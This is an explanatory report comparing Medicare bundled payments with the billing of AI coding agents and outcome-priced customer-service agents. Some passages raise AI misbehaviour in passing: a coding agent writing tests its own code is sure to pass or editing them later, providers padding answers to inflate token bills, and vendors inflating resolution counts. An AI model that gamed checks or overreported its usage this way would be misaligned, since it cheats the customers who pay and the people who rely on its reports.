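On 1 January 2026, Medicare began a wider programme, the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM). It covers five kinds of surgery, listed in CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM)*: heart bypass, major bowel operations, hip and knee replacement, hip fracture repair and spinal fusion. The programme runs until the end of 2030 and is compulsory for nearly 750 hospitals in 188 areas, according to *Hospitals can use 2026 to prepare for CMS TEAM bundled payment risk* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers.

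The hospital is responsible until 30 days after the patient leaves, compared with 90 days at Geisinger and in the joint-replacement programme. The price therefore does not cover a wound infection that appears in week six, and the hospital can again earn money by treating it.

Medicare sets TEAM's target prices from average spending in each of nine regions over three years, adjusted for patients' risk and for quality, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Preparing for TEAM*. This eases the problem of the moving price, because a hospital that cuts its own complications barely changes the regional average and so can keep its savings for longer. But a hospital that is expensive for its region starts with spending well above its target.

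In 2026, hospitals can earn bonuses but owe nothing. From January 2027, they can gain or lose up to 20% of the target price. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *A new test for value-based care*, safety-net and rural hospitals may stay on the bonus-only track for the first three years, with bonuses limited to 10%.

So far, the figures for TEAM are forecasts. The surgeons' college cites analyses projecting that two-thirds of hospitals would lose money, and HFMA's *TEAM could cost most participating hospitals millions, analysis finds*, published halfway through the first year, reports a similar projection for 721 hospitals. These projections estimate what hospitals will owe and don't measure whether patients have fewer complications. Hospitals may also change little in 2026, the bonus-only year, because they lose no money if they do nothing.

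From January 2028, Medicare will require most hospitals in the country to join an expanded version of the earlier joint replacement programme (CMS, 2026). The expanded programme will cover the first 90 days of recovery, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS locks in 2.3% inpatient hospital base pay increase*.

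## Coding agents that charge for repairing their own code

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a software project, runs commands and tries again when something fails. Many companies that sell coding agents charge for each piece of work, so a customer who asks an agent to fix a bug in code it wrote usually pays for the repair too. Hospitals charged the same way under fee-for-service, and Medicare has spent almost two decades trying to stop paying them extra when care goes wrong.

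### How the meter runs

Vendors measure the work in tokens, credits or effort. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as of November 2026: $8 per million tokens it reads, $40 per million it writes, including its reasoning, and $0.20 per million for recently read text kept in a cache. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends the whole conversation back to the model with every request and makes another request each time it uses a tool, so a long job consists mostly of re-reading. Anthropic says companies that use Claude Code spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month.

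Lovable, which builds web apps from written requests, sells credits. In November 2026, its *Credits and usage* valued a credit at $0.25 on the Pro plan and gave examples of what a request might use, such as half a credit to recolour a button or 1.2 credits to add a login. Replit, whose agent also builds whole apps, charges by effort. Replit says each completed request has one price, which rises with the complexity of the work.

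To see how a bug affects a bill, suppose a developer pays Fable 5.2's token prices and asks an agent to write the checkout page from the earlier example. The next day the developer finds a fault and asks the agent to fix it. The first repair fails, but a second one a few minutes later works. The prices below are real, but the token counts are invented.

| Step | New text read | Text written | Cached text re-read | Charge |
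|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the page | 100,000 | 30,000 | 3 million | $2.60 |
| First repair, which fails | 150,000 | 15,000 | 2 million | $2.20 |
| Second repair, which works | 20,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 million | $1.26 |

The repairs cost $3.46, more than half of the $6.06 total. The first repair costs nearly as much as the page because the cache lasts only five minutes by default for customers who pay by the token. The cache has expired by the next day, so the model has to process the whole conversation again at full price.

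### What the vendor gains from a bug

In the gain-per-failure formula, r is the $3.46 the vendor charges. Suppose computing costs the vendor half of that, so k is $1.73. If the vendor gives no refund, T is zero, and its gain from the bug is $1.73 minus B, the future business it loses.

Under a flat subscription, the vendor loses money on repairs instead of making it. The customer has already paid, so r is zero and the same two repairs cost the vendor $1.73. But Claude Code's business plans limit each person to an allowance that resets every five hours and every week, and an employer can let staff buy more usage once the allowance runs out. A customer who uses up the allowance on repairs and then buys more is again charged by usage.

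Metering can encourage testing, and a subscription can discourage it. Suppose a test run costs the vendor $0.30 in computing, sells for $0.60 and prevents a bug like this one in every tenth job. Under metering, the vendor makes $0.30 on each test run and loses an average of $0.17 in profit on repairs.

| Billing | Profit on the test | Change in profit on repairs | Net per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered | +$0.30 | −$0.17 | +$0.13 |
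| Flat subscription | −$0.30 | +$0.17 | −$0.13 |

Metered billing lets the vendor earn more from extra work of any kind, including prevention, as long as customers will pay for it. A vendor that charges a subscription earns more by doing less work, so it may prefer an agent that stops early and leaves some bugs for the customer to fix by hand. A test that prevents the shop's $500 in lost sales in one job out of ten is worth $50 to the shop, but neither way of billing makes the vendor take that into account.

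### What the vendors' terms say

Replit treats a repair as a new request. According to its billing guide from early December 2026, bug fixes typically cost less than complex builds. Customers on the Core and Pro plans also get a Free Mode, with an allowance that resets every five hours and a weekly limit, so some repairs cost them nothing. This is more generous than in June 2026, when Replit described all Agent interactions as billable in its documentation. In the paid modes, a request to plan work still costs money even if no code changes.

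Replit does not refund AI usage charges to customers who are unhappy with the code. Its *Billing and refunds* guide (December 2026) explains that Replit has already used the computing power. A hospital that treats an infection it caused has also already used its resources, but Medicare does not accept that as a reason to pay. The guide suggests asking Replit for a plan first to avoid rework, though in a paid mode the customer pays for the plan too. The June version suggested a setting that made the agent review its own code to avoid "costly rework".

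Some customers have asked for refunds anyway. In a thread on Replit's forum, *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a user wanted compensation for three days of a blank white screen. They blamed the agent, which eventually fixed the bug at their expense. Another user had switched from Replit's agent to using Anthropic's Claude directly. A third put the share of fixing and debugging at 80%. People with complaints are the most likely to post, so the thread shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

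Effort pricing also makes a repair bill hard to check. *"Effort Based Pricing" seems real fair* is a customer's account of paying $8.78 for a set of automated emails that took the agent 135 actions, then about $2 for a follow-up that took 15. At the first task's rate, the follow-up would have cost just under $1. The customer suspected a "catch-up mechanic". A more ordinary explanation is that the agent had to re-read a long conversation before making a small change, as in the checkout bill, but the customer had no way to tell.

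Replit does refund its own billing errors. On 11 July 2025, shortly after it introduced effort pricing, a mistake in the cost calculation overcharged about 6% of paying users for roughly six hours. According to Replit's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, the company identified everyone affected and reimbursed the full cost of the affected work without waiting for claims. Replit's records showed who had paid what, so d was close to 1, and the refund could not exceed what customers had been charged. When a customer's app has a bug, someone has to establish that the agent caused it, and the loss may be many times the fee.

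Lovable has made some repairs free. Its help page *I lost credits because the AI produced an error* (April 2026) says that a request uses credits even when the result is not what the customer expected, but that the "Try to fix" button is free. The button makes Lovable's agent scan the app's logs and attempt a quick repair. Another help page, *What should I do if an issue does not resolve* (May 2026), estimates that the button resolves about 60% of simple issues. Customers have to fix the rest, and harder problems, by hand or with ordinary prompts, which use credits. The November page on credits doesn't mention the button, so the evidence that it is still free comes from the older help pages.

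The free button gives Lovable a reason to prevent errors that show up in logs. But if a checkout page adds the wrong sales tax without crashing, the logs may show no error, and the customer will probably need a paid prompt to fix it. Because every free repair costs Lovable money, the company also has a reason to keep the attempts short.

Customers who have already paid for failed repairs get little. Lovable's *I lost credits to repeated errors that didn't fix the problem* recommends the free button and invites them to contact support if a system issue used the credits unfairly. Like Replit, Lovable distinguishes its own outages and billing faults from bugs in the code it writes. It also offers a command that keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated goal, at a noticeably higher cost. The customer pays for every attempt, whereas under a warranty the company would cover the failed ones.

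### Selling the inspection

Anthropic sells bug prevention as a separate product, Code Review, which it launched on 9 March 2026 as a preview for business customers. It uses several AI agents to look for bugs in a proposed change before anyone adds it to the project. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Code Review* gives an average price of $15 to $25 per review, billed on tokens and not covered by the customer's plan. If a company sets the product to run whenever a developer uploads new code, each correction triggers another paid review.

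A review costs four to seven times as much as the two repairs in the checkout example, so whether it is worth buying depends on the harm a bug does. If a missed bug costs $500, a $20 review pays for itself if it catches one in every 25 changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that in the company's own use, the tool found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and 31% of changes under 50 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Those findings include minor ones, and Anthropic did not say how many would have cost anyone money.

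Anthropic also said that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. A company that sells both an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it earns more when there is more to review. It could therefore profit from a careless first draft, but also from good code, because customers pay for a review whether or not it finds a bug.

Customers can buy code review from other companies. In August 2026, Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Simulator* (2026) put the average cost of a run of Bugbot, a rival tool from Cursor, at $1.00 to $1.50. Codacy sells its own review tool at a flat price, so it has an interest in making metered tools look expensive. It notes that its comparison does not show whether more expensive reviews find more bugs.

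### Whether vendors profit from mistakes

Vendors' revenue is easier to find than their profit. *Metered Agent Pricing Drives Replit Revenue*, from the investment research firm Sacra, credits the usage pricing that Replit introduced in late 2024 with a large rise in revenue per user, partly because customers now paid when they asked the agent to debug. They also paid to build, test and deploy, and Sacra does not separate repair from the rest. Revenue also does not show how much Replit kept. When an app builder runs on another company's model, part of each repair fee goes to that company, so the builder may earn little on a repair that the model's maker profits from.

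Economic theory and laboratory work show that charging by usage can reward waste. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that when a provider charges a constant price per token, its revenue rises in proportion to the tokens it reports, which gives it a reason to overreport. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) develops five methods a dishonest provider could use to lengthen answers, all of which increased the bill substantially while mostly preserving the answers' usefulness. It also proposes that customers check for padding by adding an instruction that would normally lengthen the answer. If the length barely changes, the provider may already have been padding it. Neither paper is evidence that any vendor does this, and both are about length rather than errors.

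Competition gives vendors a reason not to profit from repairs. Anthropic cut its price when it released Fable 5.2, from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40, which makes each repair cheaper for the customer. Losing a customer also costs a vendor far more than it earns from one bug. If a developer who spends $200 a month leaves a year earlier than they would have, the vendor loses $2,400 in revenue, about 700 times the $3.46 from the repairs. If the vendor's profit margin is the same on both, one departure for every 700 such bugs cancels the gain. The forum user who moved from Replit to Claude shows that switching can be easy.

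Anthropic advises developers to give Claude Code test cases, so that it catches mistakes before they have to ask for a fix, and to clear old conversations that add to the bill. This fits this account, because a company trying to sell more repairs would not publish that advice.

Deliberate sabotage is therefore unlikely. Underinvestment in prevention is a more realistic worry, as it was with hospitals. Customers who blame the vendor gain little by leaving if its competitors' agents make similar mistakes and bill the same way. As long as few people leave, the vendor has little financial reason to spend more on preventing bugs than its customers will pay for directly.

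No published study appears to have measured whether how a vendor bills affects how many errors its agent makes. Cursor may have the data for one. It replaced Bugbot's $40 flat price with a usage price at each customer's first renewal after 8 June 2026, so customers with different renewal dates were on different pricing at the same time. Renewal dates depend mostly on when customers signed up, which makes the comparison a little like Medicare's lottery for joint replacements. Cursor could check whether Bugbot missed more bugs, or took longer to find them, under one price than the other.

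### How often the code needs fixing

The size of the incentive depends on how often agents' code fails. Most of the research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests (proposed changes) that coding agents submitted to open-source projects on GitHub, mainly in the first half of 2025. Merging a pull request means adding its changes to the project.

The study closest to the billing question is *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. It counted a later change as a possible fix if it was labelled as a fix, arrived within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators checked a sample of these, and a language model judged the rest. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a confirmed one. Over a shared period and within the same projects, the odds of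 needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes for agents' changes, and in those cases its vendor could be paid twice. Together, the two percentages imply that about three merged changes in 100 led to a second job for the same agent within a month. At $3.46 per job, that adds about 11 cents per merged change, or 4% of the $2.60 cost of the first attempt. This amount is small, although Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe their rates as minimums because they missed slower repairs and repairs in other files.

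Most paid rework probably happens before merging, while the developer and the agent are still revising a draft, and these studies don't include the prompts. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers rejected 46.41% of the fixes proposed by four agents, which suggests how much rework there could be. The customer pays for the computing whether or not anyone uses the result. But a rejection is not always the agent's fault, since developers also turned down fixes for problems they considered low priority.

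Other researchers got different answers about whether agents' code is worse than people's. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for commits (saved changes) whose messages indicated that a developer had undone earlier work on the main file in each pull request:

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
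| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Users choose which agent gets which job, so the table can't show which one writes better code. The rates also depend heavily on the method. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million projects, found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% less often than they reverted people's. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain a change that led to a bug.

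Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much these disagreements come from measurement. They followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects and ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole changes. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, usually went unmodified for longer than people's code. Devin works more independently, and developers modified its code sooner than people's code in 15 of 22 versions. That number dropped to 3 when the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. They also re-ran five published designs on their data, and in each case changing a single choice changed the result.

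So the evidence doesn't establish that agents' code in 2025 needed much more repair than people's, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' figure of 1.62 is one estimate among several. Today's agents are also much better. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change, Anthropic reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 32.4% for the version before it. About half of the attempts at these difficult tasks still fall short, and customers billed by usage pay for those too.

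### Who caused the bug

A rule that made vendors repair their own bugs for free would need a way to decide which bugs are theirs. Suppose a coding agent writes a checkout page that charges customers 100 times too much. The agent assumed that the shop's database stores prices in dollars, but an older program stores them in cents. The agent could have checked, the older program's author could have labelled the column, and the developer could have specified the unit in the request.

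The usual way to trace a bug is a method called SZZ, which takes the lines that a repair changed and uses git, the software that records a project's history, to find the commit that last touched them. Whoever last wrote a line did not always make the mistake. SZZ alone would attribute the checkout bug to the agent if the repair edits the agent's line, and to the older program if the repair edits that instead. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that the choice of algorithm for comparing two versions of a file alone changes SZZ's answer for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. *Between the Commits* (2026) applies a broader form of tracing to a project written entirely by AI, linking each block of code to its commit and to whatever prompted the agent to write it.

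The customer's instructions affect who is to blame for a failure, and the repair policy affects how carefully the customer writes them. In Cooper and Ross's model, a full warranty gives the buyer less reason to take care. If all repairs were free, a developer could type "make it better" and let the vendor pay for the agent's guesses. A vendor can reasonably refuse to cover that, but refusing to refund any repair also spares it from paying for mistakes that were clearly the agent's.

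Medicare dealt with a similar problem by requiring hospitals to record which conditions a patient had on arrival. The equivalent for code would be to save a copy of the project and the customer's instructions before the agent starts, run the project's tests several times, and run them again when the agent finishes. Several runs are necessary because some tests fail at random.

| Before the agent starts | After it finishes | Medicare's nearest flag | Likely cause |
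|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes | Test fails | N, developed later | The agent |
| Test fails | Test fails | Y, present on arrival | Older code |
| No test covers it | Bug appears | U, too little information | Unknown |

Comparing code before and after a fix is practical on a large scale. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker on projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes written by agents, to isolate the problems each fix introduced. Larger changes introduced more problems, and most of the apparent differences between agents disappeared after the researchers controlled for the size of the change.

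Most disputes would probably fall in the last row, because new features have no tests yet. If a contract treated U like N, as Medicare does, the vendor would have a reason to make its agent write tests before it starts coding, and those tests would cost little compared with a $20 review. The customer would have to approve the tests and keep a copy that the agent can't edit. Otherwise the agent could write tests that its own code was sure to pass, or change them later. Approving the tests would also settle some arguments about instructions, because a developer who approves a test that expects prices in dollars can't later blame the agent for using dollars.

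Anthropic's Code Review already has a label close to Medicare's Y flag. It marks a bug as "Pre-existing" if the bug was in the project before the change under review. But the vendor's own software assigns the label after the change is made, and there is no record from before the work to check it against. No payment depends on the label today. If Anthropic had to repair its agent's bugs for free, each "Pre-existing" label would save it money, and customers would have the same reason to distrust the label that researchers had to distrust hospitals' flags.

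Some vendors avoid tracing individual bugs by making promises about the result. Cognition, which makes Devin, offers a productivity guarantee, and several sellers of customer-service agents charge only when the agent resolves a customer's problem.

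## Customer-service agents paid per resolved conversation

A customer-service agent is AI software that answers a company's customers by chat, email or phone. Some agents also act for the customer, for example by issuing a refund. Several vendors sell these agents through outcome-based pricing, charging only when the AI delivers a defined result. The deployer, here the company whose customers need help, pays nothing for an attempt that the contract counts as a failure. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of companies that build AI products, 23% charged this way, up from 18% six months earlier. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* describes other versions, including a fixed fee that the vendor partly refunds if the agent's success rate drops below an agreed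 level.

Intercom launched its agent, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, recalled that buyers in early 2023 did not want to pay for something that might not work. Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, so it lost money on every sale at first. The company later renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of it in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*).

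Charging per resolved conversation is an improvement on metered billing. When Intercom's agent, Fin, fails and a person has to take over, Intercom has paid for the computing and earns nothing. This applies only to failures that the contract counts as failures, so a lot depends on the definition.

### What Fin charges for

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its agent Fin resolves, whether the resolution is confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" after Fin's last answer, and assumed when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. When Fin is used with other companies' helpdesk software, a resolution is assumed after 24 hours without a reply. Intercom acknowledges that it also charges for conversations that customers leave because the answer frustrated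 them, since these count as assumed resolutions.

Intercom also charges $0.99 for some conversations that its agent, Fin, hands to a person. A deployer can write a procedure for Fin, such as collecting the details of a damaged parcel and then passing the case to staff. If Fin completes the steps, Intercom charges for a "procedure handoff", although nobody has yet solved the customer's problem. This is reasonable if the deployer wanted only the details collected. For sales work, Intercom charges $9.99 for each potential buyer who meets the deployer's criteria and $0.99 for each one Fin rules out.

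Intercom charges nothing if the customer asks for a person, if Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation over, if a procedure breaks down, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. The written rules do not provide for a cancellation if the customer instead phones, emails or opens a new chat.

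Stripe introduces Fin as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. The actual rule is much broader.

### When a colleague steps in

*Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) is an Intercom customer's account of supporting venues that sell souvenir photos, where a fault means a growing queue and lost sales. Fin, Intercom's AI agent, answers first. When its instructions were wrong, support staff often stepped in before the venue had asked for a person, and Intercom charged for an assumed resolution. During a server outage, support staff wrote to every affected venue, and Intercom charged about $1 each time. It would have cost less to wait while stressed venue staff tried useless steps.

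Without the rule, a deployer could have staff reply after every correct answer and never pay. The same difficulty arises in Cooper and Ross's model of warranties, where both sides can affect whether the product appears to fail. Another forum user suggested letting deployers cancel charges and investigating any account that cancels unusually many, which would deal with most of the cheating.

At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer charge if a human colleague replied after Fin. Within two weeks it withdrew the announcement on its forum, in the thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025). Intercom said it had described the billing wrongly, and that it charges whenever the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. The current rules are the same, except that Intercom doesn't charge when Fin replies that it has no answer.

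In the same thread, a user describes a small audit. Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 conversations and marked 16 as resolved, but the user judged that nine of the 16 had not been solved. That would make the true rate 17.5% rather than 40% (the post gives 12.5%, which doesn't match its own counts). The sample comes from one unhappy customer and the questions were unusually difficult, so it is weak evidence of how Fin performs in general.

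### How other vendors define success

| Vendor | Price per resolution | Silence needed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | 24 hours | Fin gave an answer and the customer asked for nothing more |
| Zendesk | $1.50 in advance, otherwise $2 | 72 hours | A language model reads the conversation and judges the request resolved |
| Salesforce | $2 | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by phone | At least two turns, no explicitly negative final feedback, no request for a person |
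| HubSpot | $0.50 | Up to 72 hours | No handoff to a person |
| Sierra | Negotiated | Not published | Criteria agreed with each deployer |

Zendesk has sorted conversations into tiers since 18 May 2026. If the customer stays silent for 72 hours and the model judges the problem solved, the conversation is a "verified" resolution and counts against the deployer's allowance. If the model does not judge the problem solved, the conversation is a "contained" resolution, which is free. This is stricter than the rule Zendesk introduced in August 2024, under which the model mainly had to confirm that the answer was relevant.

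Salesforce promises no charge for its Agentforce Help Agent if the customer "walks away unhappy". In Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explains that the agent counts a customer as unhappy only if they give negative feedback or ask for a person. If they say nothing until the session ends, Salesforce charges $2. When asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said Salesforce cannot see why customers leave or what they do next.

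Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* commits the company to clear criteria agreed in advance and, "in most cases", no charge for unresolved or escalated conversations. Depending on how well it negotiates, a deployer could get a better definition of a resolved conversation than any of the published ones, or a worse one. OpenAI now lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. That fits a prediction in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on contract theory, that if a few sellers dominate the AI market, only buyers with enough market power will be able to negotiate payment by outcome.

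Prices under these definitions are hard to compare. HubSpot's $0.50 is a quarter of Salesforce's $2, but a deployer can't tell which is cheaper per solved problem without knowing what share of each vendor's resolutions actually solved the customer's problem. In a Taiwanese news report, *AI成果計價遇測量困境 業界籲建立明確標準* (葉, 2026), Lou Blatt, product chief at Intrado, points out that only the customer knows whether the problem has gone away, and the customer has usually left by then.

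### A bill for 1,000 conversations

As an invented example, suppose an online shop uses Fin for 1,000 conversations a month. Fin solves the customer's problem in 500 of them, and in 250 the customer asks for a person. In 150, the customer gives up in frustration without asking for one. In the other 100, the customer accepts a wrong answer and leaves satisfied, at least for now.

A stricter rule might cancel the charge if the customer contacts the shop again by any route within seven days. Suppose 90 of the frustrated customers do so, along with 40 of those who got a wrong answer and 20 of those Fin helped, who have a new, unrelated question. None of them returns to the original conversation, so Intercom's own refund rule doesn't apply.

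| What happened | Conversations | Charged under Fin's rule | Charged under the seven-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 500 | 500 | 480 |
| Left in frustration | 150 | 150 | 60 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Asked for a person | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 600 |
| Bill | | $742.50 | $594.00 |

The vendor would report a resolution rate of 75% under its own rule and 60% under the seven-day rule, while the true rate is 50%. The seven-day rule cuts the number of failures the shop pays for from 250 to 120. It also costs the vendor 20 fees it had earned, which could justify a slightly higher price per resolution. The shop still pays for failures when customers buy elsewhere or discover the mistake in week three.

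The shop might still be happy with Fin's rule. A conversation handled by a person costs about $10 to $15, according to Sacra's *Per-Resolution Pricing Aligns Incentives*. At $10 each, having people answer all 1,000 conversations would cost $10,000. With Fin, the shop pays Fin $742.50 and spends $3,800 on staff to help the 250 customers who asked for a person and the 130 who came back with the same problem. It saves more than half, so it has little reason to argue about $148.50.

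### Why losing the fee is a small sanction

Suppose each of the 100 wrong answers costs the customer $40, perhaps because Fin gave the wrong deadline for returning a pair of shoes. Together, the customers lose $4,000. If a rule identified every failure, the vendor would lose $99 in fees, about 2.5% of what the customers lost.

Suppose the vendor could spend $300 on extra testing that would halve the wrong answers and save customers $2,000. Under the perfect rule the vendor would earn 50 more fees, or $49.50, which is less than the testing costs. Under Fin's actual rule it would earn nothing extra, because it collects the same $0.99 for a wrong answer that the customer believes as for a right one.

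A wrong answer can even earn Intercom more than a right one. Intercom charges once per conversation, so if Fin gives a customer the wrong deadline and then the right one in a new chat the following week, Intercom can collect a second $0.99 for correcting the mistake.

Withholding the fee may also save nothing for a deployer that has paid in advance. Intercom's base plan for using Fin with other companies' helpdesks costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, which expire if unused. A shop that uses 30 pays $49 even if Intercom cancels the charge for one of them.

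Losing the shop in the example, at 1,000 conversations a month, would cost Intercom $8,910 a year in fees, 90 times the $99. Intercom therefore has good reason to keep Fin's answers accurate, as long as the shop notices when they aren't. O'Reilly told Stripe that the whole company now concentrates on raising resolution rates, which is the right goal only if the conversations counted as resolved really are.

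The deployer's interests may also conflict with the customer's. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* describes a loyal customer who decides that returning an item isn't worth the trouble. The vendor earns its fee and the shop keeps the price of the item. The customer bears the whole loss but has no say in how the vendor and the shop define success. Liability law determines whether the customer can recover the money.

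### Gaming the count

Under most of these contracts, the vendor isn't paid if the customer asks for a person, so it earns more when fewer customers ask. Deployers have an even stronger reason to discourage these requests, since each conversation handled by a person costs them at least $10. Hospitals facing the readmission penalty likewise admitted fewer returning patients.

Intercom lets a deployer have its agent, Fin, collect information before passing a customer to staff. If a customer asks for a person, is asked for more details and gives up, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Fin's rules for other helpdesks don't include this provision. When older rules were in force, a deployer complained on Zendesk's forum that an automatic message saying the office was closed, with a link to a contact form, counted as a resolution. A forum moderator advised adding a step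 that transfers the customer to staff even when none are online.

The vendors can reply that they give up money to avoid keeping customers away from staff. By default, Fin hands frustrated customers to a person without charge, and if no one is free, Salesforce's agent opens a case for staff to handle later. Zendesk has gone further with its Unlimited plan, introduced in November 2026 and still in early access. The plan charges from $0.99 for each issue, whether AI, a person or both resolve it, according to Tutova (2026), *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its*. Under that plan, Zendesk has much less to gain from keeping customers away from staff, although the deployer still pays the staff's wages.

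Counting a conversation as resolved when the customer doesn't reply is the opposite of Medicare's rule for infections, which counts missing information against the hospital. Vendors can fairly defend the practice, because many satisfied customers never write back and charging only for confirmed resolutions would underpay them. One deployer on Intercom's forum reported that even after improving Fin's material, only about 30% of conversations ended in a confirmed resolution.

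Still, a customer's silence is weak evidence that the problem was resolved. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of phone lines for American food benefits, found that callers abandoned an average of 54.5% of calls before reaching anyone. Many of those callers still needed the benefits and had to try again. The figure can't be applied to Fin, whose silent customers have at least received an answer, but it shows how many people can leave a service without help.

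Vendors can also make silence more common by not asking customers whether they were helped. In May 2025, a deployer reported that Intercom's support staff had described plans to remove the "That helped" and "Talk to Human" buttons from Fin's chats. Fewer prompts would lead to fewer recorded complaints, just as hospitals that order fewer scans find fewer blood clots. Intercom may have just wanted more natural conversations, since customers can still type either reply.

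A flat price per resolution makes easy questions the most profitable for the vendor. A password reset takes little computing and nearly always succeeds, while a disputed bill takes more and often has to be passed to a person, which earns the vendor nothing. Hospitals had a similar reason to avoid expensive patients under Medicare's fixed price for joint replacement. In customer support, leaving harder questions to people is partly a benefit. One deployer on the forum sensibly kept Fin away from its most important customers and from those who usually asked things it couldn't handle. But a deployer may pay $0.99 for questions that a search of its help pages would have answered.

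O'Reilly expects vendors to charge different prices for simple and complex questions, and Sierra already treats a quick answer and a long technical problem as different outcomes. Higher prices for complex questions would reward vendors for taking harder cases, but would also give them a reason to upcode, or label cases as harder than they are.

Zendesk's rule, which has a language model check each conversation, removes some false resolutions that a timer would count. But Zendesk runs the model and earns up to $2 for each conversation the model passes. Hospitals had the same conflict of interest when their own coders decided which infections had been present on admission. Zendesk does forgo the fee when a conversation fails the check, and its *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* warns that a bot that doesn't solve problems just scales "false success".

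The larger problem is that the model is given only the text. If the shop's help page gives an old returns deadline, Fin's answer will match the page, the customer will say thanks, and a model that compares the two will find nothing wrong. The result also depends on the model's instructions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reproduces the rules one language model used to score calls handled by people. One rule forbids marking staff down if the customer shows no dissatisfaction at the end. A billing check with that rule would pass nearly every conversation in which the customer goes silent. Zendesk's instructions may be stricter.

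Deployers can check whether the conversations they paid for were resolved. Intercom shows them every conversation it charged for, and Salesforce offers full transcripts in a dispute. The shop in the example could contact a random 100 of its 750 billed customers. If all of them replied, it would find about 33 failures, give or take nine, which is enough to show that the 75% rate is wrong. At $10 a call, the check would cost more than the month's bill, but a company with 100,000 conversations a month could easily afford it. Many customers won't answer, however, and those who gave up in anger may be the least likely to. Mansfield, who advises companies that buy from Salesforce, recommends writing the definition, the billing checks and the remedy for disputes into the order form.

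### Whether customers get help

The published success rates come from the vendors. Fin's maker says it resolves 76% of queries on average. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, and Zendesk's chief executive told Fortune that AI agents resolve 80% to 90% for its most advanced customers. The vendors use different definitions, so these rates can't be ranked, and none of them measures how many people had their problem solved.

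A vendor can also raise its automation rate by redefining it. Since 18 May, Zendesk's rate has included contained resolutions as well as verified ones (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). If 1,000 conversations produce 500 verified and 150 contained resolutions, the rate rises from 50% to 65% even though no more customers got help. Medicare's longer claim form similarly made readmissions appear to fall faster. Zendesk handled its change better, because it announced it, recalculated up to two years of past figures and still charges only for verified resolutions.

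No published study appears to have examined what happened to customers who stopped replying and whose conversations vendors billed as resolved, or tested whether paying by outcome makes an agent's answers more accurate. Deployers have much of the data needed to study those customers, because they can match billed conversations with later calls, emails, refunds and cancellations from the same people.

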